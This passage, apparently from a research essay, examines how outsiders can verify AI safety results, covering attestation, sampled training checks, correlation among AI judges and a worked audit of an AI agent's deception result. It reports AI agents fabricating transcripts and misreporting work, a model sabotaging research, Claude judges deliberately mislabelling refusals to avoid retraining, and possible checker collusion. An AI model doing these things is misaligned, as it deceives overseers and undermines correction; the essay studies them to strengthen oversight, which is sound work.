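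Intel (2025) replied to the earlier work that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. This position is defensible for most cloud customers, who mainly worry about hackers and other customers and can expect the cloud company to guard its buildings.

Hardware attestation is much less satisfactory for an audit when the AI developer runs the test in its own data centre, because the developer then has the kind of access that the hardware makers exclude from their security guarantees. The signature on the attestation may be valid, but a reader still has to trust the developer not to have tampered with the machine. A bank's confirmation letter would have the same weakness if the bank wrote it in an office that the audited company controlled.

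The verifier can reduce this risk by putting the machine in a building that the developer doesn't control, or by having somebody seal and watch it. A cloud company could do this if it is independent enough of the developer. Attestation is more useful against a misbehaving AI system than against its developer, because software can't physically open a server. An attested test could give a developer good evidence that the model hadn't changed its own score, even if outsiders would want more evidence.

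In April 2026, researchers reported that a malicious cloud operator could infer some secrets from machines protected by TDX. Such leaks threaten the secrecy of the model and the questions more than the accuracy of the score. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) answered that software inside the enclave can prevent them if its programmers follow Intel's security advice. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported that Intel would retire SGX, its older enclave system, in favour of TDX. Relying on one system is simpler, but De Meulemeester and colleagues forged TDX's reports.

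On November 12, AMD announced chips with protection against sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The chips belong to its Versal line of specialised devices, so they don't protect the servers that AI developers already have. But they suggest that a chipmaker can take responsibility for defending against physical attacks when customers want it to.

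### Checking training by sample

The hidden faults that worry alignment researchers mostly arise in training, and a test score doesn't show how a developer trained the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The proposed system, AFTUNE, is for customers who supply the data and settings but can't see the provider's model.

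The provider divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. During training, it saves the numbers at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random. An enclave recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the saved numbers, allowing for small rounding differences. Each block fits in an enclave even though the whole model doesn't.

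The customer must keep secret which blocks it will check until all the hashes have arrived. Otherwise, the provider could cheat only in the blocks that won't be checked. For the same reason, auditors avoid telling a company which invoices they will check.

AFTUNE lengthened training by 11% to 28% for a model with 14 billion parameters and by 18% to 36% for one with 8 billion. It also needed at least 179 gigabytes of storage for 2,048 training examples with the larger model. Checking one of its blocks took between half a minute and about two minutes.

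Sampling is more likely to catch a provider that has tampered with more blocks. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are wrong and the customer checks 10, the chance of picking at least one bad block is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only one block is wrong, the chance is 1%. Jin and colleagues estimate that a customer who checks 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of catching a provider that skips a quarter of the training. But if the provider alters a tenth of the model's parameters in a single step, a customer who checks half of the blocks may still miss it half the time.

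Sampling is best at catching a provider who saves money by doing much less work. It is less suited to the safety problem of hidden behaviours, because someone planting one would try to change as little as possible. A very cautious verifier can check every block, but that takes much more computation.

The same system can check individual answers by recording the numbers that pass between blocks as the model writes. Jin and colleagues found that the model must calculate with higher precision than usual for this, because deliberate changes could otherwise be as small as ordinary rounding errors.

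AFTUNE also takes the base model as given. The provider publishes a hash of that model, and the checks begin from there. If the base model already has a hidden objective, the objective may survive even if every later block is correct.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. A developer could commit to a model's weights, run the model on a question, and produce a proof that this model gave this answer. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights. The verifier doesn't have to trust the chip maker, and physical access to the machine doesn't help anyone cheat, because a wrong calculation should not yield a valid proof.

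The drawback is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. According to Jin and colleagues, current systems take thousands of times as much computation as running the model, and one needed up to 15 extra minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a proof for a 500-token answer would take more than five days. A developer could perhaps prove one disputed answer this way, but not ten thousand test conversations.

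Proofs about training are even harder to produce, because training involves far more calculation than generating one answer. Jin and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, a system that produces such proofs for language models, but only when training changes a small part of the parameters. Another approach, VTUNE, adds special examples to the training data and later checks for their effect on the model. It takes less computation, but it detects only providers that skipped the training altogether.

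A complete training proof would cover every step from the first random weights to the released model. Because each step starts from the numbers that the previous step produced, the proof would leave no gap for secret extra training. An auditor who relies on bank confirmations can never be as sure that a company has no other loans. But nobody can yet produce such a proof for a leading model, and Brundage and colleagues likewise consider their two highest assurance levels out of reach for now.

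| Method | Exact claim | What one must trust | Measured cost | What a false confirmation would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | This record existed by a date and has not changed | Whoever kept the hash and date | Almost nothing for one file | A record that was false from the start, or several commitments of which the developer opens one |
| Append-only log | Nobody has changed or removed an entry | Readers who compare copies | Not measured here, but small | Separate versions for different readers, or tests outside the log |
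| Statistical fingerprint | The answers fit the claimed model | The auditor's copy of the model and list of honest settings | Under 16 cents and 2–8 GPU minutes | A few answers from a very similar model |
| Attested test | This model got this score on this test | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | About 48 times the GPU price in the prototype | A forged attestation or a flaw in the enclave's software |
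| Sampled training check | The checked blocks follow from the agreed data and settings | The enclave, and the secrecy of the sample | 11–36% more training time for language models | Tampering in a few blocks that nobody checks |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | The committed model gave this answer | The mathematics and the proof software | Thousands of times the normal work | A flaw in the software or the mathematics |
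| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The stated data and steps produced this model | The mathematics and the proof software | Too high for full training of large models | The same, or training after the proof ends |

### Accurate records of bad tests

All of these methods protect a record's integrity, which means that the record is what some process produced and nobody has altered it since. They don't establish that the record is true, which depends on whether the process was good and its inputs were real.

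If Wirecard had entered each of the 200 million transaction records it gave KPMG in a perfect append-only log on the day it created the record, KPMG would have known that nobody had edited the records afterwards. KPMG would still not have known whether the payments had happened, and the log might even have made the fraud more convincing.

A safety test can fail in the same way without any fraud. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the enclave will correctly sign the good score. If an AI system invents the transcripts of an experiment, their hashes will still match.

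In the earlier example with 1,000 models, 900 of the 955 that passed the test, or 94.2%, had no hidden objective. Suppose dishonest developers report 20 of the 45 failures as passes. Then only 900 of the 975 reported passes, or 92.3%, would be models with no hidden objective. Attestation could remove those 20 false reports and bring the figure back to 94.2%, but raising it further would require a better test.

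Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. Attested tests and shared logs can do a lot to make claims checkable, but they don't make the evidence any more suitable, and a signed score may lead readers to forget that problem.

A verifier can still narrow the gap by choosing carefully what goes into the record. In the case peralice found, Claude Fable 5.2's descriptions didn't match its code. A commitment to the descriptions alone would have preserved the misleading part. A commitment to the code, the raw outputs and the list of all runs would have given a later reader with the time and skill the material to find the discrepancy.

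## Can one AI system independently check another's evidence?

Few people have time to read a full record. One person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed in Anthropic's search for security incidents would have needed more than 400 working years. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company also uses several automated layers, including a model that reviews other models' work and an agent that investigates, before a human responds.

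Human reviewers may lack skill as well as time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for reducing bad behaviour in a model. The best methods from Claude agents beat theirs. People could struggle to keep up even as reviewers, although checking a method is usually easier than inventing one.

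A verifier might therefore ask a second AI system to review the first one's transcripts, code and conclusions. This is less clearly outside confirmation, because the second model reads the same files as the first and, unlike a bank, has no record of its own. It can add a fresh reading, but that helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. There is reason to expect some shared mistakes, because the two models may have learned from much the same text by similar methods. They may also have the same developer, or one may be a later version of the other.

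### How alike are the models' mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

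Two models from the same company shared somewhat more wrong answers, and so did two accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A verifier who chose these models because different companies made them would in effect have had only one checker.

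Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so raw agreement makes them look more alike than they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Unrelated models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. The measure also accounts for a model's confidence in each option.

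They then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because the similar models were often also more accurate. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

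In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when each was compared only with other developers' models. They could not show that similarity causes the generous scores, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without making it worse. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from auditing a research project.

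Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of judges:

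effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For three judges, this gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, where unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item. When the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote may even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%.

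Some of these shared errors could be errors in the answer key, since good judges will all be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. In Hossain's test, the three judges disagreed with the key about 8% of the time. If 3% of the key's labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were unrelated, their measured correlation would still be about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and saw little change, but they used ten weaker judges that were wrong on more than a third of the cases, so bad labels mattered less. I would therefore treat 0.56 as an upper estimate for this test.

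Mistakes in answer keys can't explain all the errors that models share, however. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that estimated quantities. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those items made little difference. The models still erred in the same direction on the same quantities.

### What a second checker adds

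Suppose a false claim passes every checker 5% of the time because of a fault they all share. The rest of the time, it passes each checker 5% of the time separately. True claims always pass. The chance that a false claim passes n checkers is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05ⁿ

Because true claims always pass, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this chance. The last column shows the ratio a verifier would get by wrongly treating the checkers as independent.

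| Checkers that accept the claim | Chance that a false claim passes all of them | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if their errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.75% | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 5.24% | 19.1 | 105 |
| 3 | 5.01% | 19.95 | about 1,080 |
| 10 | 5.00% | just under 20 | about 13 billion |

The second checker is worth having, since it nearly doubles the ratio. The third adds almost nothing, and no number of checkers can raise the ratio above 20, because one false claim in 20 passes all of them. A verifier who starts at 90% confidence reaches 98.9% with one checker and 99.4% with two, and remains at about 99.4% however many more are added.

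Improving the individual checkers would not help much either. If each checker separately let through 2.5% of false claims instead of 5%, two checkers would give a ratio of 19.8. If the verifier instead reduced the shared fault from 5% to 2.5%, the ratio would be 36.

The 5% figures are invented, but the results are close to what one can calculate from real judges. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the chance that two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong:

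p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation ρ between their errors. For two of Hossain's frontier judges, with 8% errors and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives an overlap of 4.8%. They would both be right about 88.8% of the time, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 19. One judge alone has a ratio of 11.5, and two judges with uncorrelated errors would have a ratio of 132. If the answer key inflates the correlation, the ratio for the two frontier judges is higher than 19, though probably still far lower than 132.

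The hard limit of 20 assumes a fault that fools every checker. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) instead assumes that a common factor makes some questions harder for all models and that each model adds its own random error. A large panel might then include one checker that avoids the common error by luck, so unanimous approval would keep gaining some value as the panel grows. But the verifier would have to let a single objection outweigh many approvals, and would also reject more true claims.

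### Would another developer's model be better?

Using a checker from a different company helps little with ordinary mistakes. In Hossain's test, the errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between three Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models that anyone can download, using probes on their internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both probes in a cross-family pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and with another type of probe the cross-family pairs did slightly worse.

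Frontier models do make different mistakes from much weaker ones. The correlation between the errors of Hossain's frontier judges and those of five small models was only 0.07. But the small models were wrong on about a third of cases, so a small model still often approves a frontier judge's errors. By the formula above, agreement between a frontier judge and a small one has a likelihood ratio of about 17, slightly below that of two frontier judges.

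Developers can also run their own safety tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025, when both published their results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface, after Anthropic had relaxed some of the safeguards. The Claude models were very good at protecting secret instructions, but less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. They also refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. In tests for scheming, Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, and Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than off.

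Anthropic found some sycophancy in every OpenAI model it tested except o3, and was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, the exercise was much closer to outside confirmation than asking a rival's model to reread a report. Each company brought tests that the other had not designed, and a competitor has a reason to look for faults. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's good results for OpenAI's reasoning models matched its own findings. The companies may also have had a reason to go easy on each other, since each was grading the other, but both published some unflattering results.

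The exercise also had weaknesses. After OpenAI accounted for an automatic grader's errors in one jailbreak test, the Claude models performed about as well as o3. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that people had developed to defeat OpenAI's own models, so they might miss vulnerabilities specific to Claude. Tests through a public interface could confirm how Claude behaved but not how Anthropic had trained it.

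*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces. The team included researchers from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did. The researchers had developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results show that the behaviour can recur, but not that Google's model is generally worse.

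GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, classified all the runs, including its own. The Claude models therefore had a judge from another company, but the OpenAI models did not.

### Changing the method or the evidence

Rewording the instructions given to AI judges seems to do almost nothing to make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues had five models compare two responses directly, and then had the same models rate each response before comparing them. On their main dataset, errors were just as correlated between judges that used different procedures as between judges that used the same one.

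A verifier may do better by measuring how different the models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs. Two texts take up less space when compressed together if their structure is similar. They corrected for length and for how often each character appeared, which gave them a measure of how differently two models write.

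Models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested. Panels of five models chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels. Choosing models whose answers differed only in meaning did not help. If the chance of a shared fault in the earlier example also fell by a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%, the highest possible likelihood ratio would rise from 20 to about 22. That gain is small, but measuring differences in writing requires no answer key and works with any model that will answer questions.

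Giving the checkers different evidence made them more accurate but not more independent in a study by Gorbett and colleagues. The study compared models' stated verdicts with probes that read the models' internal activity on the same claims. Two stated verdicts both accepted 13.3% of false claims, while two probes both accepted 9.1%. Nearly all of this drop came from better accuracy. The overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

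Both methods still judged the same statements. If an AI system's description of its work differs from its code, unrelated checkers who see only the description could all miss the problem, but a single checker with the code could find it. The verifier's choice of which files to provide can therefore create or remove a failure shared by all the checkers, whichever models do the checking.

Gorbett and colleagues also have a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each checker separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If two checkers accept both statements, they share an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their stated verdicts were false, and this test could prove errors in at least 2% to 11%. It can't detect the error if both checkers consistently say that 61 is larger.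 A verifier could similarly ask whether an agent altered a log and, separately, whether it did not, but finding no contradictions would be only weak evidence that the checkers were right.

### Checkers with a stake in the verdict

Lynch and colleagues found that AI judges can also identify the right answer and misreport it. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for instance because it would support mass surveillance. The judges had to say whether the model had complied, and the correct answer was always no. But the researchers also told the judges that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models out of refusing on such grounds.

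Five Claude models then gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for judges from four other developers. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, so the Claude models had not simply misread the transcripts. In some of their written reasoning, judges acknowledged the refusal and said they were changing the label to protect behaviour they thought was right.

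The researchers picked cases that involve values Claude models tend to have, so judges from other companies might do the same when a case involves their own values. Still, using a judge from another developer made a much bigger difference here than it does for honest mistakes. A verifier using two AI checkers probably gains more from the second company's different interests than from its different training data.

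Stricter instructions reduced the Claude judges' error rate to between 7% and 23%, and some declined to give a label instead. With the original instructions and an explicit option to decline, they still gave the wrong label in 4% to 27% of calls. The verifier can also avoid telling a checker what the verdict is for. In the test, leaving out the stated consequence reduced Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 86% to 28%, though the judge still had the information that it was working in a training pipeline.

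These judges worked separately, but most of them returned the same false label. Models that coordinated on purpose would be harder to catch, because they could keep their measured error rates low by being accurate on ordinary claims and lying together only about the important ones. A verifier can make coordination harder by choosing the checkers late and preventing them from communicating, but models with the same goals may not need to communicate.

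People can also check a random sample of the claims that all the AI checkers accepted. If they examine 300 and find no errors, the error rate among accepted claims is probably below 1%, provided they can recognise errors. As with sampled checks of training, though, this would probably miss a few rare lies.

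## How would one confirm a single AI-generated safety result?

In an invented case, a developer's AI research agent reports that a change in training cut a model's rate of deceptive answers from 8% to 0.5%. The agent ran the same 4,000 test episodes on both versions of the model and counted 320 deceptive answers from the old version and 20 from the new one. In each episode, the model answers a factual question and is then pressured to change its answer, for instance by a customer who wants to hear that a product is safe. If the model switches from a true answer to a false one, an AI grader marks the episode as deceptive. The developer wants to release the new version, and an outside verifier has to decide whether to sign a statement that relies on the 0.5% figure.

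The invented change closes 94% of the gap to a perfect score on deception in a small model. An improvement of that size is not suspicious in itself, because Anthropic reports that Claude agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for methods from six experienced researchers.

AI-generated results need careful checking because the papers can misreport the work behind them. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 on integrity, most often because the paper reported work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. The test was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single criterion. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed with 11 of its 15 papers.

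### Splitting the report into claims

The agent's result combines several claims, and the verifier needs different evidence for each. Each claim can fail in a way seen in the financial frauds.

| Claim | Failure to look for | What it would look like here | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave these answers | Forged reply | Transcripts that the agent wrote itself | Compare them with the original records |
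| These are all the relevant records | Surrendered channel | The agent chooses or copies the records for the verifier | The verifier draws the sample and fetches the records |
| The new version is the one for release | False respondent | A different version answered the questions | Compare the model files |
| Only 20 answers were deceptive | Colluding respondent | A grader that favours the agent's result | People regrade a sample, and outsiders use their own grader |
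| The model now deceives people less | Wrong or narrow question | A test that measures something else | Review the test's design and try different tests |

*RIDAR* (2026), which describes a system for auditing research agents, has useful definitions of the problems a verifier might find. If there is no record of the work, the agent fabricated the result. If the records contradict the description, the agent misreported work it did. If the records neither support nor contradict a claim, the agent overstated what it had shown. For example, the claim "the model is now honest" would be an overstatement even if every number were right.

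Finding 0.5% somewhere in the agent's files would do very little to confirm the result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced a sample of numbers in papers from the same benchmark. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. A check that only searched the files for the number accepted 87% to 95% of these. In one case, the figure 0.1000 appeared 24 times, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

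Their checking program also compares the words around each number, but it skips numbers with one significant digit, such as 0.5%, because they match too many unrelated entries. The verifier should therefore ask which run produced the result and look for the 20 deceptive answers in that run's output. If the number can't be clearly traced to its source, it may still be right. People could trace most of the numbers the program could not certify.

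### How many transcripts should the verifier check?

The developer's server records every prompt and answer in real time. The agent can read these records but can't write to them, and the verifier fetches them without the agent's help. A dishonest developer could still alter them, unless an outside service received a copy of each answer immediately.

Suppose the agent invented 5% of the transcripts, and the verifier recognises an invented one whenever he compares it with the original record. As with sampled checks of training, the chance of finding at least one in n random draws is:

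1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 59 draws, this is about 95%.

If 5% of the 4,000 transcripts, or 200, were invented and each had replaced a deceptive answer, the real total would be 220 deceptive answers and the real rate 5.5%. Fifty-nine clean draws are therefore good evidence that the agent didn't make up the whole experiment, but weak evidence that the rate is as low as 0.5%. Just 20 invented transcripts could hide a doubling of the rate to 1%, and the verifier would need nearly 600 draws for a 95% chance of catching at least one of them.

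The calculation also assumes that the verifier always recognises an invented transcript. If he recognised only half of them, the chance of success with 59 draws would fall to 78%. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, likewise distinguishes the risk of an unlucky draw, which a larger sample reduces, from the risk that an auditor fails to recognise a misstatement, which remains even if every item is examined.

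An ordinary program can compare all 4,000 transcripts with the stored originals, so the verifier needs to sample only what a person has to read or retrieve by hand.

In the invented case, the program finds originals for 3,988 transcripts. The other 12 episodes crashed, and the agent made up plausible conversations that ended in honest answers to fill the gaps. A sample of 59 transcripts would have had only about a 16% chance of including at least one of these 12 fabricated transcripts. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites analyses of logs in which real agents whose code had failed generated placeholder data and reported results as if the analysis had worked.

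When auditors consider leaving an item unexamined, the PCAOB has them treat it as 100% misstated. The verifier can do the same by counting all 12 episodes as deceptive. That gives 32 deceptive answers, or 0.8%, which is still a large improvement on 8%. But the agent invented data instead of reporting a crash, and the PCAOB expects auditors to consider the implications of fraud more broadly than those of an error. Even if "fraud" is the wrong word for what the agent did, the verifier should check its other results.

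The verifier must also look for runs that the agent left out. An auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones (AS 2315), so the verifier starts from the server's list of everything the agent ran. This list also shows how many training changes the agent tried. Suppose it tried 150, and each one really lowered the rate of deceptive answers to 1%. A typical change would produce 40 deceptive answers in 4,000 episodes, but the luckiest would probably produce about 25, or 0.6%. If the agent reported only that change, it would exaggerate the improvement even though the data were real.

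An AI system could help search the records, but it is likely to do better if they are organised so that the relevant part is easy to find. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors used research agents' records to look for errors in research claims. They did better with the records of DiscoveryAgent, which its developers had designed for this kind of audit, than with those of two other agents.

The original records show what the model answered but not whether the AI grader judged the answers correctly. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first. In the invented case, a person reads 300 randomly chosen answers that the grader accepted and finds no deception. Probably fewer than 1% of the accepted answers are deceptive, but that could still mean up to 40 missed deceptions. The verifier also mixes in 20 answers already known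 to be deceptive, because a reader who overlooks those could overlook others.

### Which model gave the answers?

The cloud company that will host the new version calculates the hash of the release file, and the verifier compares it with the hash the server recorded during the test. In the invented case, the hashes match. If the developer had trained the model any further after the test, the hashes would differ and the result would no longer apply to the release. Even harmless-looking training could matter. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements its agents achieved would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

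The verifier's statement should therefore name the hash and apply only to that file. Chen and colleagues used a similar rule for code in their experiments. Approval applied to the exact program the monitor had read, and an agent that edited its program had to get approval again before the evaluator would score the result. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings in general to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

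### Running the test again

Outsiders now write 600 new episodes of the same kind, run both versions on them, and grade the answers with their own grader. Neither the developer nor the agent sees the new episodes beforehand. If the agent's figures are right and the new episodes are as difficult as the originals, the old version should give about 48 deceptive answers and the new one about 3.

Chance produces some variation, so the verifier should decide before the rerun which results would count as a contradiction.

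| Deceptive answers from the new version | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8% | 98% |
| 8 | 1% | 91% |
| 12 | less than 0.01% | 54% |

Eight is a reasonable threshold for reopening the question, since twelve would clearly contradict the report and six would be a little disappointing but inconclusive.

In the invented case, the outsiders count 5 deceptive answers from the new version and 44 from the old one. If the true rate were 0.5%, five or more would occur about 18% of the time, so the result doesn't contradict the agent's figure. But rates up to about 1.8% are also plausible, so the rerun confirms a large improvement but not the exact figure. Testing the old version also helped, because a low count from the new version alone could have meant that the new cases were easier.

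If the new version had given 12 deceptive answers, the outsiders would need to find out why. They could rerun 600 of the original episodes with the original grader. If they found about 3 deceptive answers, the agent's figure would be right for the old cases, but the improvement would not carry over fully to new ones. Chen and colleagues found that training changes selected on only one benchmark did not generalise. If the outsiders found 12 again, either the original figure was wrong or something about the test had changed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that small changes in wording or in a model's settings can alter results.

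A failed rerun doesn't prove dishonesty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes an attempt to replicate 18 published studies involving language models. None of the studies that could be run reproduced fully.

### What the calculations leave out

The verifier can use the sampling calculation to check whether the transcripts are real and the rerun to check whether the rate is about right. A result could pass both checks even if the test does not measure deception.

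In the invented test, an answer counts as deceptive only if the model first gives a true answer and then a false one. Training might have taught the model to give vague first answers. If the new version gave a clear first answer in only 200 of the 4,000 episodes, 20 deceptive answers would be 10% of those, and the model would be no more honest than before. Fresh episodes of the same kind would repeat the mistake. The verifier can check for this problem by counting clear first answers, but there may be other problems he doesn't think of.

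The Frontier Model Forum recommends a methodology review for such problems. Experts examine whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, for example whether a biology test measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge. The review can't catch errors in how somebody ran the test, so the verifier also needs the rerun. Neither would rule out that the model recognised the episodes as a test and behaved better because of it.

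The verifier could sign a statement like this: "On 600 new episodes of this type, the model with this hash gave deceptive answers about 1% of the time, and its true rate is probably below 2%. The previous version did so about 7% of the time. I have not confirmed that the model is equally honest in ordinary use, or that the improvement will survive further training." A reader can rely on this statement more than on the agent's report, although it is less impressive.

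### When confirmation is refused, late or impossible

Suppose instead that the developer refuses to let outsiders run the new episodes. As with a refused bank confirmation, the verifier should ask why and look for another way to get the evidence. Under *ISA 705 (Revised)*, the international standard on audit opinions that are not clean, a refusal does not affect the auditor's opinion if another procedure provides enough evidence.

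A good alternative would be for the verifier to bring the 600 episodes to the developer's office, check the model's hash and watch the developer's staff run the episodes. Asking a second AI system to reread the agent's report would be a poor alternative because it would add no new evidence about the model.

If no alternative is good enough, the auditor's response under ISA 705 depends on how much of the accounts the missing evidence could affect. If the possible effects are serious but confined, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the named problem. If they could be both serious and widespread, the auditor either withdraws from the audit or disclaims an opinion, stating that there is not enough evidence to give one.

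This distinction also applies to AI evidence. If the outsiders could test only the new version, the verifier could still report its rate and say that he had not confirmed the comparison with the old version. If nobody could establish which model the agent tested, every figure in the report would be in doubt, and he should refuse to sign.

ISA 705 also forbids an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole from approving individual items in the same report. A similar rule would be sensible for AI, since a developer could otherwise quote a favourable sentence and leave out the disclaimer.

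A developer's refusal to allow a rerun is also evidence, as a refusal is in a financial audit. Suppose 20% of developers with a sound result would refuse, perhaps to protect secrets, and 60% of those with a false one would. A refusal would then lower the verifier's confidence in the result from 90% to 75%. These figures are invented, but they show why a refusal should lower the verifier's confidence even if many honest developers also refuse.

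If confirmation is only delayed, a smaller test may help. In 200 new episodes, the verifier would expect about 1 deceptive answer at the reported rate of 0.5% and 16 at the old rate. That difference is enough to show quickly that there was a large improvement, and the developer could release the model to a limited group while the full rerun is finished. Promising to check later does little good if the decision can't be reversed. The verifier should not sign for the 0.5% figure until the rerun is done.

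Sometimes a verifier cannot confirm a result, such as a developer's claim that its model has no hidden objective. If the developer asks the verifier to sign that claim, the verifier can describe the tests and their results but should not sign. The developer may still be able to justify release by relying on safeguards that outsiders can test.

A limited conclusion will often be the most useful choice, because it preserves what the verifier did establish. But readers may overlook the limits, especially if every statement lists many of them. The most important unconfirmed claim should come first, worded so that the person deciding about the release can't easily miss it.

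### Cost, delay and secrecy

Checking may cost more than the research. Chen and colleagues estimate that an AI researcher costs about $4 an hour in model use, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. An agent that worked for 48 hours would cost $192, excluding the graphics processors it used for training. A human who spent five minutes reading each of the 300 sampled answers and 20 known deceptions would need nearly 27 hours and cost $4,000, about 20 times as much as the agent.

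Few results from such agents need to be checked in this way, and it would be impossible to check them all. An agent may try 150 training changes, and the developer may rely on only one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating reruns on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold that would change the developer's decision. $4,000 is a small amount to spend on checking a claim that helps justify releasing a model to millions of people.

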